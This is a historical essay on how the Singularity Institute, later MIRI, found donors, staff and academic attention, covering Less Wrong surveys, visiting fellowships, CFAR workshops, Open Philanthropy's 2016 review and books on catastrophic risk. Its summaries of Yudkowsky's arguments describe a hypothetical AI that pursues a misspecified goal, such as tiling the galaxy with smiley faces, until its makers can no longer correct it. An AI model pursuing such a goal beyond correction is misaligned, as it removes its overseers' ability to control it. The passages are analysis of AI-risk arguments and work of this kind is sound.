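Tallinn was among the most valuable supporters the Institute gained in these years. From December 2010 to January 2011, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the Institute up to $125,000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That May, Karnofsky questioned him about his reasons by telephone and email, and the two edited a record of the exchange, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said that the Institute had been the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that pointing out the problem was by far its most important contribution. He put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared this to having a terminal disease, where one looks for a cure even if the time is not ideal for finding it.

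Tallinn clearly knew Yudkowsky's writing. He answered one of Karnofsky's objections with a link to an essay from the Sequences about how hard it is to word a wish so that granting it literally gives you what you wanted. But this does not show that the essays recruited him, since by then he had also dealt with the staff. He wanted the Institute to do research. When Karnofsky asked whether it should raise awareness or develop tools, Tallinn said that tools were clearly more valuable.

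The evidence about how other donors found MIRI is better. For the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come into contact with MIRI. About 35 people replied. Twenty-one named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or Less Wrong and four named his Harry Potter novel, so about seven in ten of those who replied first came into contact with MIRI through his writing.

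This is also the source of the *Timeline*'s claim that the novel was the first contact for at least four "major donors" in 2013. The claim is accurate, but "major" means a gift of more than $3,000, so the four could have given as little as about $12,000 in total, or much more. MIRI's largest gifts that year were $525,000 in a cryptocurrency from Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Tallinn. Together these made up just over half of the roughly $1.66 million it raised, and a count of donors doesn't reflect such differences in size.

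Muehlhauser asked people who were doing something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or research, how they had got involved. The novel was the most common first contact, followed by the Sequences. Larger donors were a different group, which is why their figures seem to conflict with these. The newcomers of 2013 had arrived when the novel was at its most popular, while many people able to give thousands of dollars had probably been reading Yudkowsky since the blog.

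Readers who liked this kind of writing might have found the Institute without it, so a first contact is not necessarily a cause. An anonymous donor's account in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) makes the causal link more believable. The donor wrote that discussions on Less Wrong had first convinced them that Friendly AI was more pressing than their earlier concerns. They looked through MIRI's papers and checked some facts, but this was largely "sanity-checking" after they had decided to give. MIRI chose to publish this story while trying to work out what it was doing right, so it may not be typical.

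In the 2012 survey, 961 readers reported what they had donated to the Institute or CFAR over the year. The mean was $309, but at least three-quarters had given nothing. As with the Summit, the money came from a few people in a large audience. But essays stay online, so they can reach such donors years later without another event.

Less Wrong also supplied staff. The *Strategic Plan* called the rationality community a critical source of funding and talent, and many of the Institute's visiting fellows had first encountered it through Less Wrong. MIRI kept recruiting through the site after it gave up most public outreach. In a later notice for jobs in its mathematical research on how AI systems reason and choose, MIRI advised candidates to join the discussions on Less Wrong and a related forum, and said it generally hired for this work from people it had got to know. Few conventional qualifications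 existed for the work, and this approach let MIRI see how candidates thought before making an offer, but it also favoured people who were already comfortable in the community.

### Doubts about the rationality community

Some of the earliest criticism came from readers. After the 2009 survey, one commenter worried that having so many young men in computing and engineering might turn the site into an echo chamber, where agreement among members hid how far their views were drifting from the outside world's. The commenter thought engineers were overrepresented among believers in junk science, perhaps because they worked with designed systems and expected everything to have a master plan. The commenter also worried that readers who trusted their own rationality might stray outside their expertise, as the chemist Linus Pauling had with vitamin C and cancer.

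Another reader replied that the history of science did not support this. In this reader's view, the usual pattern was a scientist who started out correct but ignored, spent years avoiding colleagues and talking to an admiring public, and gradually came to exaggerate the original claim. Something similar could have happened to the Institute, which had few academic allies and a large friendly readership. It could have become more certain of its case without anyone competent testing it.

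The surveys give this worry some support. In 2009, people who had read more of Hanson and Yudkowsky were more likely to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, both of which the essays had argued for. By 2011, however, the most committed members gave cryonics a lower chance of working than newcomers did, although they were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it. They were probably not just repeating what they had read.

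Critics outside the community found Less Wrong insular and full of private jargon. Its readers knew how it looked to outsiders. When asked in 2012 to describe the site in 140 characters, one reader called it "One of the few sane places on Earth" and another called it a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter".

Muehlhauser reported in 2014 that MIRI still found it very difficult to win donors who had not already had long exposure to effective altruism, rationality or the literature on existential risk. His answer was to send new contacts to those communities first and not to press them for money at once. This was sensible if the argument needs long preparation, but a weak argument that persuades only people who have absorbed a particular outlook would produce the same fundraising record. Agreement from AI researchers who had never belonged to the community would have been much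 stronger evidence that the argument was sound, and the Institute had little of it in 2011.

Karnofsky also told Tallinn that he liked some of what the Institute's staff had written, but saw few of the technical credentials or achievements he would expect from people who meant to produce useful innovations in AI. Tallinn answered that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that they were very intelligent and immersed in the problems. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Looks's remark had some value because he worked in the field, but he and Tallinn were both giving personal recommendations, and Karnofsky had asked about results.

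The community's central claim was that its members were learning to reason better than other people, and the surveys tried to test one part of this, calibration. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they are 70% sure of turn out to be true. In 2011 respondents guessed when Isaac Newton published the *Principia* and said how confident they were of being close. On average they were 34% confident, and 42% of them were close. The organiser concluded that they did significantly better than the general public, though the figures for the public came from a different test with 50 trivia questions.

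The next year's question was about the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman whose theorem on probability is central to the Sequences. Among respondents who were about 50% sure of their answer, only 17% were right. The organiser called the results "atrocious", then reran the figures for about 210 people who had been active for at least two years and found that they had done no better.

A commenter on *2012 survey results* objected that a single question cannot measure calibration. Almost everyone will seem overconfident if the question is harder than it looks, and underconfident if it is easier. Only a pool of questions averages this out. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the flattering 2011 result. Neither question tested whether people who had read the Sequences were better than others at judging an argument about AI, which Yudkowsky's plan depended on.

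## Residential fellowships and workshops, 2008–2019

From the summer of 2008, the Singularity Institute brought small groups of selected people to the San Francisco Bay Area, usually housed them together, and gave them work to do. Some Less Wrong readers took part and lived with the Institute's staff. The approach continued after the Institute was renamed MIRI. CFAR used it in four-day workshops, and in August 2019 MIRI and CFAR were still offering a fortnight of free food and lodging to people who might work on AI. These schemes reached far fewer people than the Summit or the blog, but they gave newcomers weeks to argue with someone who knew the subject.

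### The house in Santa Clara

The first version was a summer internship programme in 2008. One intern called it a lot of fun and very educational, and wrote more than a year later that ideas from it still informed their thinking. In early 2009 Salamon announced on Less Wrong that the Institute might run a summer project and was finding out who was available. The site had temporarily banned discussion of AI, so the notice needed a special exemption. Salamon did the first screening of applicants, who only had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk.

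Salamon (2009) recalled in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that fifteen readers spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara. The call went out around the start of December and replaced the summer intake with a year-round one. By 2010, Visiting Fellows stayed for between a week and three months.

Applicants emailed Salamon to say why they were interested and what they could do, with some evidence. They could also suggest projects. Salamon believed that several brilliant people had never written because they doubted they were good enough, and told readers, "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." The reasoning was that losing a good applicant would do far more harm than reading an extra application. The Institute paid for room, board and, if necessary, the flight, but offered no other stipend. One reader replied that a month without salary would be hard to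 manage. These terms suited students and people between jobs, and Less Wrong had many students.

The call listed six sample projects. Two were research projects, one on decision theory and other "non-dangerous" foundations of AI, and the other to write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might improve itself. In the other four, which were closer to outreach, fellows could help plan a popular book, improve Less Wrong or its wiki, produce articles and videos on AI risk for "key groups", or edit The Uncertain Future, a website that turned a visitor's estimates into a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. Fellows also helped prepare the Summit.

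A commenter asked why an organisation that wanted to build Friendly AI was recruiting from Less Wrong, a mostly amateur website, and not from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the US military's research agency. Others answered that engineers trying to build AGI were not working on making it friendly. That explains why the Institute didn't copy the engineers' projects, but it is a weak reason for not recruiting the engineers. The more practical explanation is that Less Wrong readers already cared about the problem and would come without pay.

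### Life as a Visiting Fellow

Kaj Sotala, who became a fellow in April 2010, kept a blog about the house under the name xuenay. In *Travel diary, days 38-47*, he interviewed Mike Blume, a doctoral student in particle physics who had come for the summer of 2009 and stayed. Blume had found Yudkowsky's essays through links on Reddit, and reading them had led him to admit to himself that he no longer believed in Christianity. He became one of the higher-ranked authors on Less Wrong. Salamon then proposed a meeting of readers while passing through Santa Barbara, and the next day talked with Blume about existential risk.

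As Blume remembered the argument, billions of lives were at stake, so a person with a 0.1% chance of changing the outcome would do as much good as one who was sure to save millions. The size of the stakes persuaded him, and he asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara. The multiplication is right, since a thousandth of 7 billion is 7 million. But the argument depends on one more person having close to a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome, and nobody had a way to estimate that. When Karnofsky told the staff in 2011 that he would not support a project with an infinitesimal chance of an enormous benefit, they agreed and said that only other people made that argument on their behalf. This did not contradict what Blume had heard, because a thousandth is not infinitesimal.

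Blume tried several jobs. He helped with an economics paper but concluded that others, such as Steven Kaas, were much more productive at writing them. He ran the house's computers and set up a private copy of Less Wrong where residents could discuss projects. When he arrived, only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so he got his licence at 24. He liked being able to feed ten people from one pot. By the time of the interview he had given up his doctorate and was working at another supporter's start-up. He hoped to get a steady programming job and pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

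Sotala said that he and some others had found it hard to adapt to a programme that let people do more or less whatever they wanted, though he had come to prefer it. The house had recently introduced a points system to guide fellows towards the projects the Institute thought most valuable, though fellows still chose their own. Blume liked the idea but had not used the system. He thought the programme's main purpose was to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard the problem of existential risk is, and that it should also start a community that would keep working on the problem. He thought the programme still needed better ways to make people disciplined and productive.

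Other visitors had equally mixed duties. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of the 2009 programme working on the Summit's website, The Uncertain Future and some papers. Another fellow, who stayed a month, taught someone to program in C, proofread, helped with a grant application to the US National Science Foundation and prepared for the Summit. He also drafted a paper on Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. He argued that the problem gets worse as an AI becomes more powerful. A third visitor compared a two-week stay to a very long Less Wrong meetup, and left with one finished post, a wiki entry and a place "in the network". This visitor planned to pursue a career elsewhere and give money.

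Nearly all the surviving accounts are favourable, and the month-long visitor complained only about the local sourdough bread. However, several are comments under the Institute's own recruitment notices, where a disappointed fellow would have had little reason to write. The accounts are good evidence of what fellows did and that many enjoyed it, but they contain little information about how much useful work came out of the house. The typical stay was short for finishing a research paper.

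### What a fellow cost

In February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that the programme cost $15,000 a month, which comes to $180,000 a year, more than a third of the Institute's estimated spending. The interview notes don't include the number of fellows, but if there were about ten, as Blume's ten diners suggest, each cost about $1,500 a month. A three-month stay would then have cost $4,500, an eighth of the lowest full-time annual salary at the Institute.

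The notes give conflicting accounts of pay. According to one line, every fellow received $1,500 a month on top of room and board. According to the next, only Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received this stipend. The second account fits the budget better, because ten stipends would have used up the whole $15,000 and left nothing for room and board. Three stipends would have left $10,500 to house and feed ten people, or about $1,050 each.

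The staff also said that the programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations. At the 2011 rate of spending, that would mean nearly $180,000 in gifts connected with the fellows, or between two-fifths and three-quarters of everything the Institute raised that year from donors other than Thiel. The programme may have cost less in earlier months, or the staff may have counted gifts from people who would have given anyway. The notes do not include the calculation.

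### Where fellows went afterwards

Within two and a half years of its first summer in Santa Clara, the programme had helped to supply the Institute's next leaders. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled that while living in Los Angeles he had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow. He later became one, and the Institute hired him as a researcher in September 2011 and made him executive director two months later. Louie Helm, who had taken over some of the house's computer work from Blume in 2010, became director of development, in charge of fundraising, in September 2011.

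Others went on writing about AI. MIRI (2013), in its strategy for that year, cited a 2010 paper by Kaas and colleagues and a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sotala as examples of research on how AI might develop and what to do about it. It also expected a survey of proposals for handling AI risk, by Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to reduce its need to write more introductory papers.

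Not all of these careers can be credited to the programme. The fellows already read Less Wrong, already worried about AI and could leave their other commitments to move to California. Some of them would have ended up working for the Institute, or writing the same papers, without ever living in the house. Blume's case is more persuasive than most because he can name the conversation that made him leave physics. But that conversation took place before he became a fellow, so it is better evidence for the effect of local meetings and Salamon's powers of persuasion than for the effect of the fellowship.

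The fellows who are remembered are the ones who succeeded. Fifteen people came in the summer of 2009 alone, and a fair count would include those who went home and did nothing more about AI. A better test would compare how much useful work fellows and applicants the Institute nearly accepted were doing five years later. The Institute accepted people informally and never set up such a comparison.

The fellowship may have been most useful as a long job interview, since living and working with an applicant for two months reveals far more than a CV. In that case the house was worth having even if its residents learned nothing, but the benefit was better hiring rather than a larger supply of capable people.

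### From fellowships to rationality training

The fellowship in this form ended in March 2011. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, a reader who wanted to visit the Santa Clara house that January had heard that it was moving to Berkeley, and learned that the fellows were in temporary quarters. The fellowship's replacement, a "Rationality Bootcamp", would run from the first week of June to mid-August. As the name suggests, the emphasis moved from the Institute's projects to the participants' own thinking. CFAR took over this work as a separate organisation in 2012.

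CFAR said its long-term aim was a community of competent, clear-thinking and well-meaning people who could solve important world problems. It was also unusually willing to test itself, running a small randomised trial in 2012 and then a larger study without a control group. The larger study, Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, surveyed people who attended four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, once about a week beforehand and again about a year afterwards. Of 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 took the second, and their average age was just under 27.

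Some of the changes in the table are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 62nd.

| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
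| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Confidence in handling problems | 0.16 | Yes |
| A logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures in the full results improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one, so these people's answers had probably changed. But the four largest changes in the table are on questions CFAR wrote itself. On the established psychological scales that improved, the gains ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

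Keys pointed out that the main difficulty with the two biggest effects was that participants might report planning for obstacles and using their emotions more without actually doing so. CFAR workshops teach people that they should do both, so participants know afterwards which answer is the good one. To get around this, CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, but it had not finished collecting the answers.

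The missing 61 people could also have distorted the results. If none of them had changed at all, the true effects would be only 69% as large as measured. Keys thought this too pessimistic. His evidence was that CFAR followed up after the last two workshops until 88% of people had replied, and the average improvement there was the same as in the whole sample. But his measure of improvement combined only the questions that had shown significant gains, which exaggerates the overall effect.

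Without a control group, it is hard to tell what would have happened anyway. Keys explained that a proper one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. Instead he checked whether people who took the second survey after 15 months had improved more than those who took it after six, as they should have if they were simply improving over time. They had not. This is a sensible check for slow, steady growth, but it would miss people who signed up at a low point and would have recovered within a few months anyway. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether people tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and the average answer was slightly on the high side, though staff impressions are weak evidence.

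In the 2013 Less Wrong survey, people who had attended a workshop reported finding a useful new technique every 81 days, compared with every 154 days for other readers. Most of that gap could have come from the kind of person who signs up, because participants in the later study were already finding one every 98 days before they attended. The later study still found an improvement, to once every 59 days.

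The results were weakest on reasoning itself. In one question, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and Anne's marital status is not given. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. CFAR gave the question to half the participants before the workshop and half afterwards. In the first group 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Less Wrong readers had scored 46% in 2012. On three other tests, including one of calibration, the group showed no significant bias to begin with, so the tests could not show whether the workshop reduced it.

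The larger omission, for existential risk, is that the study did not examine participants' effect on the world, so it cannot show whether anyone took up work on AI because of a workshop. The small 2012 trial supported two of the findings, on emotional stability and confidence in handling problems. Even taken at face value, the research shows only that people who spent four days with CFAR felt somewhat better and more effective a year later, which is a respectable result for a self-improvement course.

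### Workshops for mathematicians

When MIRI turned to research in 2013, it used the same method with a narrower group. Its first mathematics workshop, in November 2012, had four participants, and the second, in the spring, had 12. MIRI expected later workshops to have four to eight people and cost about $5,000 each, or $625 to $1,250 per person, roughly what it had spent to house a fellow for a month.

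The four people at the first workshop made progress on a problem about self-reference. An AI that rewrites its own code has to judge whether the new version will reason correctly. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of mathematics cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that insisted on proof therefore could not approve a successor that reasons the same way it does. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

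A related result, published by Alfred Tarski in the 1930s, is that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Replacing truth with probability leads to a similar contradiction if a system has exact access to its own probabilities. Let G be a sentence that states "the probability of G is less than 1". If the system assigns G a probability of 1, it can deduce that G is false and should have a probability of 0. If it assigns G a lower probability, it can deduce that G is true and should have a probability of 1. Participants at the workshop developed a probabilistic logic that avoids this contradiction by giving the system access to its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but never exactly. The system can therefore assign G a probability of 1 without being able to rule out that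 the true figure is slightly lower. The participants also produced an early version of a set theory along the same lines.

MIRI thought that mathematics would spread more easily in universities than its arguments about the future. Mathematicians can take an interest in a clear problem whether or not they think it matters to society, while readers of research on AI risk must first accept several disputed assumptions. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. The Institute had rarely received this kind of attention. But they were responding to the mathematics, and they didn't have to agree with MIRI about AI to do so.

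The workshops also let MIRI try people out. MIRI had little money for hiring and said that small workshops with different people were a better way to learn how to produce this research. By 2016, most of its research staff were fairly recent hires. Open Philanthropy described that staff without saying how many had first come to a workshop, so the cost per recruit cannot be calculated.

The later programmes combined the mathematics with CFAR's training. MIRI and CFAR jointly ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers. Its fifth annual session was held over two weeks in August 2019 in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Participants learned CFAR's techniques, heard MIRI's view of AI safety and the main disagreements in the field, and then spent several days on open research problems with the staff. AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a five-day programme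 held about every two months, had less mathematics and more computer science.

Admission had become much more formal since 2009. Applications for the 2019 summer programme closed at the end of March, and the organisers interviewed finalists in April before sending out decisions. They also asked participants to avoid major appointments and deadlines during the two-week programme. A newcomer in 2009 might have ended up improving a wiki, but by 2019 the field had established research questions, and the programme particularly suited people interested in "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

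### Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI in 2016

Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, made the most thorough outside assessment of the research. In 2016 it was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked for the five best results of the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff so that it could judge whether MIRI's next hire would make a valuable contribution. Four of the results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check, and the fifth was about systems that reason about their own reasoning, the subject of the first workshop.

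Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI presented one of the results on probabilities in person because it had not yet written it up. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it might make AI safer. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to discuss the research.

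Reviewers found the MIRI research they assessed "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" as a whole, and the advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning, so this doubt looks more serious now.

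MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. This had some merit, because few people were qualified to judge the subject. But the reviewer of one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, called it technically impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done, so in at least that case an outsider was evidently able to recognise good work of this kind.

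A stronger objection concerns the verdict on relevance, which came from the advisers, while the outside academics mainly helped to judge how much progress MIRI had made. According to MIRI (2016), four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different research programme. They believed that safety research should stay close to current machine learning, and MIRI was bound to do badly by that standard. But they were familiar with MIRI's ideas. One of them, Paul Christiano, had collaborated with MIRI and was the most optimistic about its work, and Dewey had written papers that MIRI counted as Friendly AI mathematics. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion on relevance "particularly tentative".

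Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and turned down a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It doubted MIRI's research, and several of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. The grant was partly for the results of MIRI's outreach, which MIRI had mostly given up three years earlier. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values since 2001, when very few others were paying attention, and most of those involved in the decision agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also inspired or helped other researchers, and had given substantial early support to CFAR and to SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school students. Open Philanthropy also counted part of the grant as payment for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

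In the same assessment, Open Philanthropy believed MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case colleagues associated them with MIRI. Open Philanthropy did not publish examples or try to measure the damage, but it was well placed to notice because it knew both MIRI and the machine learning researchers on its own panel.

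Open Philanthropy still increased its funding in 2017. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* records a recommended grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier amount per year. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $2,652,500 over two years, for research and for a summer fellows programme, internships and workshops for computer scientists.

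## Edited volumes and academic papers, 2006–2012

Visitors to the Institute's house and workshops spent days or weeks hearing the case for worrying about AI. A busy academic was unlikely to spend that long, or to read hundreds of blog posts, but might read a chapter from a respected publisher. A printed chapter also gave other authors something to cite.

In February 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas anywhere in academia that would take them. Karnofsky thought that people with rare insight should be able to produce achievements that outsiders would recognise, and the staff offered their attempt to publish in traditional journals as one test of whether they could. By its own count, the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all its earlier years combined. But the books and papers that did most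 to bring the subject to academics came from people outside the Institute, who either invited its staff to contribute or cited them.

### AI beside asteroids and plagues

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. It covered AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword, and *Nature* called the book "a mine of peer-reviewed information", as quoted on the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book. The grouping could lend AI risk credibility, because scientists can count craters and past epidemics, and a reader who bought the book for those subjects would find AI treated as one more danger with its own expert. But the praise was for the whole book, and a sceptic could accept the chapter on asteroids and still reject the one on AI.

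Yudkowsky wrote the AI chapter. His August draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The published version, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), adds that there are no data on AI disasters to correct people's biases. He later reused much of the text in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

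Yudkowsky's main target was a fallacy that he illustrated with cheesecake. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also need a motive to make them. People make the same mistake when they argue that AI will wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could. He therefore advised against predicting what "AIs" in general will do. He thought the task was to find one particular design whose good effects its makers could justifiably predict, much as a civil engineer can design a bridge that will carry 30-ton vehicles without knowing whether an arbitrary structure would.

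He described two ways to fail at this. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build the wrong thing. For example, they might program an AI to bring about communism because they expect communism to make people happier. That expectation is a factual belief and may be false, but an AI with communism itself as its goal would have no reason to reconsider that goal as it learned more.

In a technical failure, the system does not do what its makers think it does. Yudkowsky told a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. All the tank pictures came from cloudy days and all the forest pictures from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted the story might be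 apocryphal, but said such failures are a real problem in building neural networks.

He applied the lesson to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and to make that happiness their goal. While such an AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by helping people, but once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. It would have pursued the same goal throughout, without deceiving anyone, and its makers would have had no chance to see the problem until it was too late to correct. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank story does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, and he had already revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help teach the machine what happiness is.

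### The Oxford conference and its survey

The book launched on 17 July 2008, the first evening of a four-day conference at Oxford's Saïd Business School. The Future of Humanity Institute's notice, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), listed increasing academic interest in a neglected area among the conference's aims. Bostrom thought it might be the first conference to cover the whole range of such risks, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* The former diplomat Crispin Tickell gave the opening lecture, on population, pollution and the loss of species. Yudkowsky rarely had such a mixed and well-qualified audience. The conference programme (2008) put him on the first morning, between talks by the law professor Jonathan Wiener and the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano.

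The organisers also informally surveyed participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
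| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI and nanotechnology weapons tied as the most likely causes of extinction. Medians do not add up like shares of a total, and some of the categories overlap, so AI's 5 points out of 19 cannot be read as about a quarter of the total risk.

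The pattern across each row is more informative. The median estimate for nuclear war falls from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction, while the estimate for AI stays at 5%. The typical respondent apparently thought that an AI disaster was fairly unlikely, but that one that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. This was close to the Institute's own reason for giving AI special attention.

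Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not state how many people had answered. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the published medians may be too high. The respondents had chosen to spend four days discussing catastrophes, and some were probably already worried about AI. The survey therefore cannot show what experts in general believed or, without an earlier survey for comparison, whether the conference changed anyone's mind.

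Even these sympathetic respondents, who agreed that AI was dangerous, disagreed about whether to slow it down. Some advised policymakers not to fund emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Others wanted crash programmes to develop them, so that the right people would have them first and could use them against other dangers.

### Singularity Hypotheses and its critics

The second book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013), was more independent of the Institute. Its editors were Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at Essex, and the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. They found that accounts of the singularity differed even on what it was, and sent prospective contributors 15 questions, including how anyone could refute the idea. They hoped to turn the idea into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" and to start a scholarly discipline.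 Springer published the hardcover in April 2013, though its copyright date is 2012.

Nineteen chapters follow the editors' overview, and 17 of them have at least one short reply from someone else. Supporters of the singularity answered some of the sceptics, with Yudkowsky replying to a chapter arguing that technological progress was slowing down and Kurzweil to one titled "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". The sceptical chapters included a report by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman on a panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers. The panel was highly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any loss of human control. Readers could therefore compare the Institute's argument with the judgement of people who worked in AI.

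The Institute's staff wrote three of the chapters. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about the difficulty of specifying human values, and Yudkowsky's chapter was the reused essay on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote the third, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon*, Muehlhauser invited Less Wrong readers to comment on it while it was still under peer review.

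Muehlhauser and Salamon defended three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They distinguished these claims from Kurzweil's and did not assume that computer chips would keep improving at the same rate, that progress would be exponential or that machines would be conscious. They also doubted every method of predicting when AI would arrive, including expert opinion, and told readers that any gut feeling about the date was probably wrong. But they pointed out that deciding not to fund safety research is a kind of forecast that AI is not near.

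Hanson, who had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, wrote the reply. A later Less Wrong post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, reproduces it in full. Hanson argued that the worry had little to do with AI. Human power has grown at an accelerating rate over the long run, and values have changed faster as power grew faster. So people now live alongside younger generations who have more power and different values, and faster change makes this worse. He thought Muehlhauser and Salamon feared their descendants, and that it hardly mattered whether those descendants were machines.

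Their solution was new. They wanted AI to have a transparent design and a clearly defined goal, and progress to slow down until someone knew how to build such a system. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", by analogy with governments that give up economic growth to keep political control. He thought it would work only if transparent designs were among the first efficient ones, and if every team either chose good values or was stopped by the first team to succeed. He doubted that the approach was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but he still thought it deserved to be among the options.

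Readers of the Less Wrong post attacked the comparison with descendants. The person who posted the reply pointed out that calling a computer virus our child would not oblige anyone to treat it like one. A commenter added that generations of humans have disagreed about gods and enemies, but not about whether to convert the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware. These are good answers to Hanson's diagnosis, since human children inherit most of what their parents care about and an AI need not. But they do not answer his objection to the proposed solution. Even if AI is nothing like a descendant, somebody still has to decide which values are good enough and stop the teams that disagree, and Muehlhauser and Salamon would have needed to explain who that should be.

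The philosopher Colin Allen was harsher about Yudkowsky's chapter. He compared its advice to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is correct but no help in practice. He complained that Yudkowsky assumed a superhuman AI without explaining how it would develop, although the risks might be quite different if it grew out of self-driving cars rather than military robots. He also noticed that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, probably because much of the text dated from 2006. Reusing it was a poor way to impress academics who had worked on the ethics of machines since then. Allen was less fair about the tank story. He wrote that if the advice was not to rely on the standard method of training neural networks, it was hardly news. Today's leading AI systems rely on that method, so the example has become more relevant.

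### Chalmers and his commentators

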